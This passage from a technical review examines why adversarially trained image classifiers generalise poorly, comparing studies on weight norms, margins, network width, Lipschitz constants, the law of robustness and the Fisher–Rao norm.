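Normalisation layers are the biggest problem when comparing weight norms. Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, subtracts the mean from each channel's values, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. If we multiply all the weights in the preceding layer by 10, each channel's standard deviation also grows tenfold and the division cancels the change. The layer's norm is then ten times as large, but the network's outputs are the same. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, can likewise shrink the norm without changing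 what the network computes. The raw norm products of two networks can therefore differ mainly because of their training settings.

Folding the normalisation into the weights fixes this. After training, s is fixed, so the layer multiplies each channel's weights by g/s. For the earlier example W = [ 3 0 ; 4 5 ], with s = 3 and g = 1 for the first row and s = 5 and g = 2 for the second, the folded matrix is [ 1 0 ; 1.6 2 ], which has a Frobenius norm of 2.75. Multiplying W by 10 raises the raw norm from 7.07 to 70.7 but leaves the folded norm at 2.75. Folding does not fix the ReLU rescaling problem, which also affects the folded network. Xiao and colleagues do not mention normalisation layers when they describe their experiments, and VGG networks are used both with and without them.

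### Dividing by the margin

Even after a network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up its outputs still lowers the cross-entropy loss. Long training can therefore increase the weight norms without changing any decision. Dividing the norms by a typical margin cancels this effect.

Xiao and colleagues set γ to the 5th percentile of the training margins, so 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images have a smaller margin. The smallest margin would be a poor choice because it depends on a single image, which may be mislabelled. The 5th percentile also fits the bound for several classes, which counts every training image with a margin below γ as an error. This adds five percentage points to the bound's error term but allows a larger γ. They also tried the 1st and 3rd percentiles, which made little difference.

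They compute margins on clean images for normally trained networks and on PGD-attacked images for adversarially trained ones. Attacked margins are correct for a bound on the robust gap, but a bound on the clean gap of an adversarially trained network requires clean margins, which are larger. Using attacked margins for the clean gap makes the ratio too large, so it is safer to report both.

The ratio also breaks down when a network misclassifies more than 5% of its attacked training images, because the 5th-percentile margin is then negative. This restriction is serious because it excludes the improved networks that Xiao and colleagues cite, which have about 80% robust training accuracy, and many networks that practitioners stop training early to avoid robust overfitting.

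### The four gaps of a VGG network

Xiao and colleagues trained 88 VGG networks, with 11 to 19 layers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Training lasted 200 epochs. The attack had a radius of 8/255, with 20 PGD steps during training and 40 during testing. Their main example is VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, with errors in per cent:

| Training | Images | Training error | Test error | Gap |
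|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Clean | 0 | 10.45 | 10.45 |
| Normal | Attacked | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Adversarial | Clean | 0 | 26.34 | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02 | 58.92 | 58.90 |

The gap is 0 because the network fails completely under attack, as network N does. Every bound on the gap holds for such a network, whatever its norms, so the result is not evidence for or against any measure. The network's attacked margins are also all negative, so the ratio that corresponds to this gap does not exist. A comparison of norms with robust gaps should therefore exclude such networks.

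Both networks have a clean training error of 0, so the clean gap and the clean test error rise by the same 15.89 points. The two increases would differ if adversarial training had left some clean training images misclassified, as it often does when stopped early.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise from 10.45 to 26.34 to larger norms, and the rise from 26.34 to 58.90 to the factors that the attack adds to the bound. The gaps of 26.34 and 58.90 belong to the same network, with the same weights, so no weight norm, including the norm product, can explain the difference between them by itself.

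The comparison between the two clean gaps mixes clean and attacked margins, but its conclusion probably still holds, because the product of Frobenius norms was much larger after adversarial training even before dividing by the margin. The (1,∞) norm, which is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one unit, was also much larger. The ordering was the same on CIFAR-100, although VGG-19 reached only 21% robust accuracy there and Xiao and colleagues consider the networks too poor for studying trends.

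Comparing normal with adversarial training gives only weak evidence that norms cause the gap, since many other things differ. Varying the weight decay within adversarial training is a better test. Adding weight decay reduced both the norm product and the robust gap of VGG-16 and VGG-19. When Xiao and colleagues raised it from 0.001 to 0.009, the norms kept falling and the gap was smallest between about 0.003 and 0.007. But training error also rose, so part of the smaller gap came from a worse fit to the training data. The margin was negative from 0.006 upwards, and at 0.009 the network had 90% error on both training and test data, no better than guessing among ten classes. The smallest norm product they found in this range, 6.01 × 10¹², was still about three times the 1.90 × 10¹² of normal training.

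They suggest this happens because networks with small norms cannot fit the attacked training images, which forces training towards larger weights. They have not tested this hypothesis at scale.

### Three ways to strengthen the training

These experiments compare normal training with a single strength of adversarial training. Adversarial training can be made stronger in at least three ways, which may affect the norms differently. A larger attack radius requires the network to give the right answer over a larger region around each image. A larger trade-off factor puts more weight on the loss within the same region. With both fixed, more attack steps bring the attack closer to the worst image in the region, so their effect should level off once the attack is nearly optimal.

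The number and size of PGD's steps can also distort a comparison between radii. PGD starts at a random point, so it may have to move each pixel by up to twice the radius to reach the worst image. Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, trained at radii of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, always with ten steps of 2/255. Those steps can move a pixel by at most 20/255, which is enough to cross the region at the two smaller radii but not at the largest, where it is 32/255 wide. He, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training*, avoided this problem by using eight steps of a quarter of the radius, which is just enough at every radius.

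Both studies train on the attacked loss alone, as Xiao and colleagues do, so λ = 1 throughout. Their results show how norms respond to the radius, but not how they respond when λ rises from, say, 0.3 to 0.7, or when β rises in TRADES.

### Larger radii and smaller loss gaps

Wen and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training reduced the clean gap in cross-entropy loss for ResNets with 56 and 110 layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and for a Wide ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet. But clean test error rose with the radius on all three datasets. The gap in error rates rose on CIFAR-10 but fell on the other two.

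They attribute this to the margins, which cluster more closely around zero as the radius grows. The network becomes less confident, whether it is right or wrong. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a less confident network can make more mistakes and still have a lower test loss. For example, suppose network P gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 when it is right and 0.01 when it is wrong, while network Q gives it 0.75 and 0.40. Both classify every training image correctly, but P gets 10% of the test images wrong and Q gets 20% wrong. Q still has the lower test loss.

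| Network | Training loss | Test loss | Loss gap | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 10 points |
| Q | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 20 points |

From P to Q, the loss gap falls by more than two thirds while the error gap doubles, which is the pattern on CIFAR-10. Wen and colleagues regard the loss gap as the more faithful measure because the error gap ignores confidence. That is debatable, because dividing all of a network's outputs by a constant can also shrink the loss gap without correcting any predictions.

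Wen and colleagues also measured the singular values of each layer, the factors by which its weight matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The largest is the spectral norm. In ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of these values was lower at radius 16/255 than at 4/255 in most layers. The decreases totalled 4.75, and the increases in the remaining layers totalled 0.44. They conclude that adversarial training makes the layers stretch inputs more evenly.

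This is compatible with the larger norms that Xiao and colleagues found, because the spread of a layer's singular values can fall while their size grows. A layer with singular values 1 and 3 has a standard deviation of 1 and a Frobenius norm of √10 ≈ 3.2. If both values become 3, the standard deviation falls to 0 and the Frobenius norm rises to √18 ≈ 4.2. In both studies, margins were smaller after stronger adversarial training. The margins are firmer evidence than the singular values, because raw singular values in a network with batch normalisation can shrink without any change in the function.

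### Gradients as a scale of strength

He and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about the gap. They measured the strength of training by what they call robustified intensity. At each training step t, it compares the largest gradient that any single example produces, with respect to the weights, under the two kinds of training:

I_t = (largest gradient norm in adversarial training) / (largest gradient norm in normal training).

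The intensity of the whole run is the fourth root of the average of I_t⁴, which gives extra weight to steps with a high ratio. For example, two steps with ratios of 1 and 3 give 2.53, while their ordinary average is 2. He and colleagues took the largest gradient within a batch of training images, once every 100 steps. The measure takes extra compute because the denominator requires a second, normally trained network. It probably also depends on the length of training, since the gradients of normal training shrink once the network fits its data.

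The reasoning is that an example with a large gradient can move the weights a long way. He and colleagues express this in terms of differential privacy, which limits how much replacing one training example can change the probability of any outcome of training. They then derive a bound on the gap that rises with the intensity and does not explicitly contain the number of parameters. The derivation assumes that the noise in the gradients follows a Laplace distribution, with the same noise level for standard and adversarial training. If adversarial training also makes the gradients noisier, the bound would rise by less.

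The experiments used WRN-34-10 models trained at eleven ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 10/255 and at thirteen ℓ2 radii. The gap between training and test accuracy rose with the intensity of adversarial training on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, under both norms.

### What accounts for the disagreement

The results for the clean gap under ℓ∞ attacks are easier to compare side by side.

| Study | Network | Radii (× 1/255) | Gap in | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
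|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | VGG-19 | 0 and 8 | error | rises | – |
| Wen and colleagues | ResNet-56 | 4, 8 and 16 | loss | falls | falls |
| Wen and colleagues | ResNet-56 | 4, 8 and 16 | error | rises | falls |
| He and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 0 to 10 | error | rises | rises |

On CIFAR-10, the studies conflict only because they define the gap differently. All three find that the error gap rises, and only the loss gap falls. Different definitions don't explain the conflict on CIFAR-100, where the error gap falls in one study and rises in the other.

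The scale used to measure training strength does not explain the disagreement either. He and colleagues found that intensity rises with the radius, so both scales put the networks in the same order, and switching between them cannot turn a rising trend into a falling one. The range of radii could matter, though. Wen and colleagues include no normally trained network and go up to a radius of 16/255, where training is much harder. If the error gap first rises with the radius and then falls as the network stops fitting its training data, both results could be correct for the radii they cover.

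Network size is another plausible reason. WRN-34-10 is far larger than ResNet-56, and Wen and colleagues attribute the rising error gap on CIFAR-10 to a network large enough to overfit. They tested this by limiting the spectral norm of every layer of ResNet-56 after each epoch. As the limit became stricter, the error gap on CIFAR-10 changed from rising with the radius to falling, while the loss gap fell throughout. A network that is large for CIFAR-10 may be small for CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class. However, going from 56 to 110 layers did not change their results, so a much wider network would be a better test.

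The effect of training length is harder to judge. He and colleagues trained for 80,000 steps, or about 205 epochs, and Xiao and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, so a difference in length does not complicate the comparison between these two. A shorter run leaves more training error and usually a smaller error gap, so a difference in length could contribute to the conflict on CIFAR-100. It cannot be the main reason on CIFAR-10, where the error gaps agree. Settling the matter would require training both architectures for the same number of epochs at radii from 0 to 16/255 and reporting both gaps.

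### When robust training keeps the norm low

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) describes a small regression problem in which robust training can raise or lower the norm. Most inputs are whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a few lie a small distance ε to either side. The true output is m times the nearest whole number, plus noise. Robust training requires the fitted curve to give the right output at i − ε, i and i + ε for every training input near i. The norm measures how much the curve bends, so it is zero for any straight line. The training problem is convex, so bad local minima cannot be the explanation.

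With m = 1, the true function is a staircase. Normal training on a small sample finds a nearly straight line through the whole numbers, which has a low norm and is accurate on most inputs. Robust training has to flatten the curve around each training point and climb steeply in between, so its norm was higher at every sample size. With 40 examples, the staircase it learned generalised poorly to steps missing from the sample, and its clean test error was higher than that of normal training. With a large enough sample, robust training had the lower error.

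When m = 0, the true function is a flat line, so the robust solution is also the simplest one. Robust training kept the norm low at every sample size. It also had lower test error than normal training, because requiring equal outputs at neighbouring inputs averages out some of the noise. Normal training on small samples often found a nearly straight line with the wrong slope. This gave a high test error but a low norm, because the norm measures only bending.

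The hypothesis of Xiao and colleagues fits the first case, where a low-norm function cannot satisfy the robust requirement, but not the second. Real datasets may differ in the same way. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training slightly improved clean test accuracy on MNIST but reduced it on CIFAR-10, and that the reduction shrank as they added training images. Larger norms after adversarial training on CIFAR-10 therefore do not guarantee larger norms on another dataset, and anyone who wants to use the norm product there would need to measure it again.

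## Varying the width: stability and sensitivity to small input changes

Most of the experiments so far varied the strength of training and kept the architecture fixed, but Wu and colleagues also varied the width. They trained 34-layer Wide ResNets with widening factors of 1, 5 and 10 on CIFAR-10 and concluded that wider networks are less stable under attack unless β also increases. Other researchers have argued that a network must be large to be robust at all. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different quantities and make different assumptions.

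### Correct and stable

Wu and colleagues call an image stable if no change within the attack radius alters the network's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong, and they call the share of stable images the perturbation stability. Robust accuracy is the share of images that are both stable and classified correctly, so it can't exceed either perturbation stability or clean accuracy.

A network that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label is perfectly stable, but its clean and robust accuracy are both 10%. Training reduces stability as the network learns to tell images apart. Wu and colleagues found that stability kept falling during training while clean accuracy held up, so they attribute robust overfitting mainly to the loss of stability. They therefore describe the real trade-off as between clean accuracy and stability, with robust accuracy as the result.

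### The width-by-β grid

The main experiment used TRADES with six values of β at each width. Training lasted 100 epochs. To limit overfitting, the learning rate was halved after every epoch from the 75th onward. The test attack was PGD with 20 steps at radius 8/255. Each cell below gives robust accuracy, clean accuracy and perturbation stability on test images, as percentages averaged over three runs.

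| β | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.81 / 76.26 / 69.33 | 54.45 / 84.44 / 68.27 | 54.18 / 84.90 / 67.25 |
| 9 | 48.01 / 73.78 / 71.92 | 55.34 / 82.77 / 70.66 | 55.29 / 84.13 / 69.08 |
| 12 | 47.87 / 72.29 / 73.33 | 55.61 / 81.59 / 72.00 | 55.98 / 83.59 / 70.18 |
| 15 | 47.15 / 70.98 / 73.79 | 55.49 / 80.69 / 72.87 | 55.96 / 82.81 / 70.87 |
| 18 | 47.02 / 70.13 / 74.63 | 55.43 / 79.97 / 73.77 | 56.43 / 82.21 / 72.04 |
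| 21 | 46.26 / 68.95 / 75.17 | 55.31 / 79.25 / 74.15 | 56.07 / 81.74 / 72.11 |

Greater width lowers stability and raises clean accuracy at every β, while a larger β has the opposite effect at every width. With β = 6, for example, stability falls from 69.33% to 68.27% to 67.25% as width increases, while clean accuracy rises from 76.26% to 84.90%.

Robust accuracy peaks at β = 9 for width 1, β = 12 for width 5 and β = 18 for width 10. Using β = 6 throughout, as earlier work did, lowers robust accuracy by only 0.2 points at width 1 but by 2.25 points at width 10. It also makes the network of width 10 look no better than the one of width 5. The exact peaks are less certain, because the curves are flat near the top. At width 5, every β from 12 to 18 gives a robust accuracy within 0.2 points of the best.

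Stability is almost the same at the three peaks (71.92%, 72.00% and 72.04%). This does not hold for other training methods, so aiming for 72% is not a general way to choose β. Wu and colleagues also ran PGD adversarial training with λ between 1 and 2. (Above λ = 1, the clean loss has a negative weight. At λ = 2, the training loss is 2L(x′) − L(x).) The best λ was 1.25, 1.75 and 2.00 at the three widths, with stability of 70.34%, 67.31% and 65.71%. The best λ at width 10 may be higher, since 2.00 was the largest value they tried. With a method that also perturbs the weights during training, the best of three β values at width 10 was 12, where stability was 76.65%.

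The claim that wider networks need a larger β is better supported. On CIFAR-100, raising β from 6 to 18 increased robust accuracy from 30.48% to 32.98% at width 10 but slightly reduced it at width 1. DenseNets, another family of convolutional networks, behaved similarly, although the wide one did best at β = 12. At width 10 on CIFAR-10, β = 18 was also the best of three settings against three attacks other than PGD, so the gain probably isn't due to a weakness of PGD. Wu and colleagues propose adjusting β automatically by width.

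These are all test accuracies, so we cannot work out from them how any of the three gaps changes with width. At β = 6, robust test accuracy is 6.37 points higher at width 10 than at width 1, so the robust generalisation gap grew only if robust training accuracy rose by more than that. Wider networks usually fit their training data better, so the gap could well have grown while test performance improved. A complexity measure that increases with width might therefore predict the gap correctly but still lead us to choose the network with lower robust test accuracy.

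### Which images become unstable

The three percentages in each cell determine how the test images divide into four groups. For example, the share of stable mistakes is the perturbation stability minus the robust accuracy. At β = 6, the groups make up the following shares of the test set.

| Images | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and stable | 47.81 | 54.45 | 54.18 |
| Correct but unstable | 28.45 | 29.99 | 30.72 |
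| Wrong and stable | 21.52 | 13.82 | 13.07 |
| Wrong and unstable | 2.22 | 1.74 | 2.03 |

The share of images classified both correctly and stably rises from width 1 to width 10. Overall stability falls only because the wider network makes fewer stable mistakes.

Misclassified images also look surprisingly stable. At width 1, the attack changes the answer on 37% of correctly classified images but only 9% of misclassified ones, although we would expect many mistakes to lie close to a decision boundary. This is probably because ordinary PGD raises the loss on the true label, which does not necessarily change the answer when the network is already wrong. If Wu and colleagues used this attack for all three metrics, as their description suggests, their stability figures are too high for inaccurate networks.

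If widening the network raised clean accuracy from 76.26% to 84.90% but left the share of stable predictions at its width-1 level, about 63% for correctly classified images and 91% for misclassified ones, overall stability would fall to 66.9%, slightly below the measured 67.25%. Higher clean accuracy is therefore enough to account for the whole fall in stability under TRADES at β = 6.

Under PGD adversarial training at λ = 1, by contrast, the same calculation accounts for only about a third of the fall in stability, from 66.48% at width 1 to 61.62% at width 10. The stable share of the correctly classified images drops from 62.1% to 58.5%. This comparison is still somewhat unfair to the wide network, because the additional images it classifies correctly are probably harder, but it is the better evidence in the grid that width can reduce stability.

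Wu and colleagues also have evidence from the training loss. With β = 6, the TRADES penalty was larger during training for the network of width 10 than for the network of width 1. The penalty does not use the label, so the problem with misclassified images does not affect it. However, it does depend on confidence, because a network that gives similar probabilities to all the classes has less room for its outputs to change. The narrow network's penalty may be smaller simply because that network is less confident.

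### From stability to the input gradient

To explain the lower stability, Wu and colleagues turn to the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which the loss changes within the attack radius of an image. If this rate is K, moving the image by ε can raise the loss by at most εK, so

L(x′) − L(x) ≤ ε · K.

For an ℓ∞ attack, K is the largest ℓ1 norm of the input gradient within the attack radius, and it has the same role as ‖w‖₁ for a linear classifier.

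A network with a large K can still be stable, because stability depends on the correct class's lead relative to the gradient. As with the norm products, multiplying all the outputs by 10 makes the output gradients ten times as large without changing any decision. A wider network may have both larger gradients and a larger lead. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, make the same objection to judging a classifier by the Lipschitz constant of its outputs.

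The next step relates K to width. Wu and colleagues consider a fully connected ReLU network with H hidden layers of m units each, and an ℓ2 attack. They prove that, with high probability over the random starting weights, the input gradient everywhere within the radius is at most of order

√(mH).

The lemma gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't justify their conclusion that the local Lipschitz constant grows as the square root of the width. A gradient that was 1 at every width, or even fell as the network got wider, would still be below a constant times √(mH). To show that the gradient grows, they would need a lower bound that increases with m.

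The proof also shows where the factor √m comes from. It splits the gradient of the trained network into the gradient at the starting weights and the change since then. An earlier result of Gao and colleagues bounds the starting gradient by order √(mH). The change is of order

(R/√m + ε)^(1/3) · H² · √(m log m),

where R/√m is the furthest that any layer's weights may move from their starting values, measured in Frobenius norm. Wu and colleagues assume that R/√m + ε is at most c/(H⁶(log m)³) for some small constant c, which makes the change smaller than the bound on the starting gradient. The width factor in the lemma therefore describes an untrained network, and the assumption ensures that training cannot alter it much.

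This assumption is very restrictive. With three hidden layers of 1,000 units and c = 1, the limit on R/√m + ε is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. Under He initialisation, a hidden layer of this width starts with a Frobenius norm of about 45, so training could change it by at most one part in ten million. The limit also applies to the attack radius. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74. Rescaling the images to length 1, as theorists often do, would reduce this by a factor of perhaps 30, but the attack would still be thousands of times too large. The lemma also keeps the first and last layers fixed and does not cover convolutional networks.

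### Initialisation can remove the effect

Even for an untrained network, the gradient grows with width only under some ways of choosing the starting weights. Take one hidden layer of m ReLU units whose incoming weight vectors all have length 1 and point in random directions. On a given image, about half of the units are active. The gradient of the output is the sum of the active units' incoming vectors, each multiplied by that unit's outgoing weight. If the outgoing weights are independent with mean 0 and variance v, the gradient has a typical length of

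√(mv/2).

With v = 1, this is about 7 for 100 units and 71 for 10,000 units, so it grows with the square root of the width, as in the lemma. With v = 2/m, as in He initialisation, it is 1 at both widths.

Zhu and colleagues (2022) examined how width, depth and initialisation together affect robustness. The small example shows why initialisation has to be included. If a theory assumes that the weights stay close to their starting values, its predictions about width depend partly on how those values vary with width. Two such theories can therefore make different predictions about width simply because they assume different starting distributions. In practice, training normally moves the weights a long way, so both theories may be wrong about the trained network.

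### The measured Lipschitz curves

Wu and colleagues also measured the gradient during TRADES training on CIFAR-10 for Wide ResNets of different widths. Finding the steepest point within the attack radius throughout training would take too much computation, so they recorded the largest ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient among the ten steps of each attack. Wider networks generally had larger values.

This evidence is more persuasive than the lemma because it concerns real networks and a realistic attack radius. It supports the claim that wider networks have steeper losses when β is the same. It does not confirm that steepness grows with the square root of width, which would require the value at width 10 to be about 3.2 times the value at width 1. The true maximum could also be higher than any of the ten values in each attack, by an amount that might differ between widths.

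The curves also measure the gradient of the loss without dividing it by the correct class's lead over the other classes. A steeper loss could mean that images are closer to a decision boundary or that the network is more confident. Dividing each image's lead by the gradient of that lead would help to separate these explanations and would take little extra computation.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) start from a different question: how large does a model have to be before it can fit noisy data smoothly? Their answer, which they call a universal law of robustness, is that a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order

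√(nd/p).

"Fits" here means that the training error is below the noise level, the error that remains even for the best possible predictor. The model has therefore memorised some of the noise. To do this with a bounded Lipschitz constant, it needs on the order of nd parameters, whereas about n are usually enough if the model does not have to be smooth.

The law assumes that the inputs satisfy a property called isoperimetry. As von Berg and colleagues define it, a function with Lipschitz constant K differs from its average by t or more with probability at most 2 · exp(−dt²/(2cK²)), where d is the input dimension and c is a constant of the distribution. So in high dimensions, a smooth function is nearly constant on almost all of the data. Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere both satisfy isoperimetry.

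The rest is roughly a counting argument. To match noisy labels, a function has to move away from its average at many of the n training points. For one smooth function chosen in advance, the chance of doing so in the right directions is about exp(−nd/K²), ignoring constants. A model with p parameters can represent about exp(p) noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about nd/K², which means K is at least about √(nd/p).

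For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. For a 40-layer Wide ResNet, √(nd/p) therefore falls from about 16 at k = 1 to about 2 at k = 8. Because the constants are missing, only the ratio of these two values means much. By that ratio, the wider network could be about eight times as smooth and still fit the noise.

The law and the lemma can both be true because they limit different quantities from opposite sides. The law gives a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope of the model's output anywhere, and this limit falls as the network gets wider. The lemma gives an upper limit on the slope of the loss near one image, and this limit rises. A wider network could therefore be more stable or less stable, and neither result determines which solution training will find. The grid fits this account reasonably well. With β = 6, the wide network's capacity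 goes mostly towards clean accuracy. With β = 18, it is as stable as the narrow network at β = 9, and its clean accuracy is more than 8 points higher.

Without isoperimetry, the benefit of extra parameters can disappear. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) gives a lower limit of order n^(1/d) on the Lipschitz constant, no matter how many parameters the model has. Intuitively, n points in a bounded region of d dimensions have neighbours about n^(−1/d) away, and a function that fits different noisy labels at two neighbours must be steep. In practice, this limit matters only when the data have few effective dimensions. With 50,000 images, n^(1/d) is 1.004 for d = 3,072 and about 3 for d = 10.

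### Average distance to the boundary

Bubeck and Sellke's law applies to smooth outputs, but a classifier's decisions jump from one class to another. Von Berg and colleagues replace the Lipschitz constant with class stability, the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. Multiplying the outputs by a constant does not change class stability. They show that, under isoperimetry and some regularity conditions, a classifier that fits noisy labels has a class stability of at most order √(p/(nd)) when d is large and p is at least n. This bound is 1/√d when p = n, or about 0.018 for CIFAR-10, and it reaches order 1 only when p is about nd.

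They report that class stability rose with width on MNIST and CIFAR-10, along with test accuracy, whereas the usual norm-based measures were largely uninformative. This can be consistent with the apparently opposite finding of Wu and colleagues, because the average distance to a boundary (class stability) can rise while the share of images farther than ε from a boundary (perturbation stability) falls. If every image is at a distance of 1.1ε, the average is 1.1ε and perturbation stability is 100%. If half the images are at 0.5ε and half at 3ε, the average rises to 1.75ε but perturbation stability falls to 50%.

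The two studies also have different aims. Von Berg and colleagues want to explain generalisation on clean data, while the grid measures accuracy under attack after adversarial training at a fixed β. Showing that class stability rises with width therefore doesn't settle whether a wider network has a smaller robust generalisation gap.

### Linking the law to the robust gap

Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between their law and robust generalisation as an open problem. In *Does Order Matter*, Mandal, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) claim to have solved it. Their proof uses squared loss and functions with outputs between −1 and 1. Here K is the function's Lipschitz constant, σ² is the noise level, and τ is how far the clean training error falls below σ².

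The expected error on new data is at least σ², with or without an attack, so the clean generalisation gap is at least τ. An attack of radius ε can move the output by at most Kε, which raises the training error by at most 2Kεσ + K²ε². Therefore

robust generalisation gap ≥ τ − 2Kεσ − K²ε².

This step is correct, but it explains little about robust gaps. With σ = 0.5 and τ = 0.11, the bound is 0.11 with no attack, 0.0575 when Kε = 0.05, and 0 when Kε = 0.1. It weakens as the attack gets stronger or the function steeper. In effect, it bounds the clean gap, minus an allowance for the damage the attack does to the training error. The large robust gaps measured on CIFAR-10 are a different problem, since they exceed the clean gaps of the same networks.

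The other half of the proof bounds the gap from above. The worst squared loss around an image depends only on the highest and lowest outputs within the attack radius. As the image changes, each of these extremes changes no faster than the original function, so both also have Lipschitz constant K. Mandal and colleagues use this to show that, for the class of all functions with this constant, attacks at most double the Rademacher complexity of the squared loss. The complexity of the class itself is of order K · n^(−1/d), as in the result without isoperimetry.

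Together, the two halves force K to be of order n^(1/d) only if the attack radius is very small. In the example, the lower bound on the gap is zero once Kε reaches 0.1, so for a fixed radius of 0.1, K = 1 satisfies the combined inequality for any number of training examples. (A function that fits the noise still needs a K of order n^(1/d), but this follows from its clean training error alone.) The proof therefore connects the Lipschitz constant with the robust gap only for functions whose outputs barely change under attack.

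The number of parameters does not appear in the result either. Bubeck and Sellke count the functions that a model with p parameters can represent, whereas Mandal and colleagues allow every function with Lipschitz constant K. They therefore do not need isoperimetry, but their theorem also makes no prediction about width.

### The MNIST test of the law

Mandal and colleagues then tested which formula fits trained networks better. They used a small convolutional network on MNIST and varied the width of its fully connected layer from 2 to 768 units, which changes the total number of parameters about a hundredfold. They trained each of the ten widths on ten sample sizes, from 1,000 to 10,000 images, and stopped when the test loss had not improved for ten epochs. After training, they passed the outputs through a tanh function, which limits them to between −1 and 1. To estimate the Lipschitz constant,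 they divided the difference in one output between two training images by the distance between the images, and took the largest value over all pairs.

The next table compares the fitted power law with the two theories, taking d = 10 as the effective dimension of MNIST.

| | Exponent of n | Exponent of p |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the trained networks | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| n^(1/d) | 0.10 | 0 |
| √(nd/p) | 0.50 | −0.50 |

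A hundredfold increase in p multiplies the fitted slope by about 1.15, whereas √(nd/p) would fall by a factor of ten. Mandal and colleagues conclude that MNIST follows the n^(1/d) law, but their fit explains only about 31% of the variation in the logarithm of the slope. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent of n, 0.105 to 0.212, lies just above the predicted 0.10. They also discarded five measurements from the two narrowest networks because the estimated slope was zero, but describe the regression as using all 100.

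The slope estimate has a more basic problem. Because the outputs lie between −1 and 1, the slope between two images cannot exceed 2 divided by the distance between them. Training raises the correct class's output and lowers the others, and tanh brings them close to 1 and −1. The largest slope then mostly reflects the distance between the two closest images with different labels, which does not depend on the network's width and tends to shrink as the sample grows. We would therefore expect a small positive exponent for n and almost none for p, even if width had a large effect on the slopes at points between the training images, where an attacker searches.

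The comparison of exponents is also a weak test of the theories because both formulas are only lower limits. A trained network can be much steeper than either limit requires, and its slope need not grow at the same rate. The networks minimised cross-entropy instead of squared loss, a mismatch that Mandal and colleagues acknowledge. They did not attack the networks or measure a robust gap, so the experiment does not test the link with robust generalisation that the theory is supposed to provide.

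### When the hidden features do not train

Hassani and Javanmard address robust test error more directly. They analyse adversarial training exactly for random-features regression and find that overparametrisation can make this error worse. A random-features model is a network with one hidden layer whose incoming weights keep their random initial values, so training adjusts only the output weights. Widening the network adds random features for the output layer to combine.

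Their result is consistent with the law of robustness. The law implies that a small model cannot fit noise smoothly, but it does not guarantee that training a large model will produce a smooth or robust solution. The analysis gives the error that results from training, so it can show harm from extra width that a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant would not reveal.

This analysis assumes fixed features, so it may not apply to a Wide ResNet. In a random-features model, training can reduce the output weight of a feature that is sensitive to small input changes, but it cannot make the feature less sensitive. Adversarial training of a full network changes every layer, so additional units could learn more stable features. Whether they do probably depends on β, and the grid suggests that a value tuned on a narrow network is often too small to make a wide network learn them.

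## Computing the logit-based Fisher–Rao measure

A product of layer norms can change when the network's function does not, as in the example of the rescaled ReLU unit. The Fisher–Rao norm avoids this problem because, for a ReLU network without biases, it depends only on the network's outputs and its number of layers. Yin and Ruan used it to derive Γ_ce, a ratio we can compute from the outputs on the training images. Γ_ce varies with both width and λ, but it has less in common with the Fisher–Rao norm than its derivation suggests. Yin and Ruan did not test it against the robust generalisation gap.

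### From the weights to the logits

Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, define the norm through the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Write θ for the list of all the weights and ∇L for this gradient on one image. The squared norm is the average over images of

⟨θ, ∇L⟩².

The product ⟨θ, ∇L⟩ is the rate at which the loss changes when we enlarge every weight by the same percentage. If it equals 3, making all the weights 1% larger raises the loss by about 0.03. The Fisher–Rao norm is the root mean square of this rate.

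For a ReLU network without biases, we don't need the weights to calculate it. If the network has l layers of weights, multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies the outputs by c^l. At c = 1, the outputs therefore change at a rate of l times their current value, and the chain rule gives

Fisher–Rao norm = l · √( average of ⟨∂L/∂f, f⟩² ).

Here f is the list of logits, the raw outputs for each class before the softmax function turns them into probabilities p_k. With y for the true class and cross-entropy as the loss, the product inside the average is

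q = Σ p_k (f_k − f_y).

So q is the average logit, weighted by the predicted probabilities, minus the logit of the true class. It is negative when the true class has the highest logit.

Two networks with the same number of layers that compute the same function therefore have the same Fisher–Rao norm, even if their weights differ. The path norm is unchanged by rescaling a single unit, but it can differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, a network with one input and two hidden ReLU units, each with an incoming weight of 1, computes the same function with outgoing weights (1, 0) as with (2, −1). The sum of squared path weights is 1 in the first case and 4 + 1 = 5 in the second.

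The Fisher–Rao norm is not a true norm, because it does not satisfy the triangle inequality. In a three-layer network with one output and absolute error as the loss, doubling all the weights multiplies the Fisher–Rao norm by 2³ = 8, whereas a true norm would only double.

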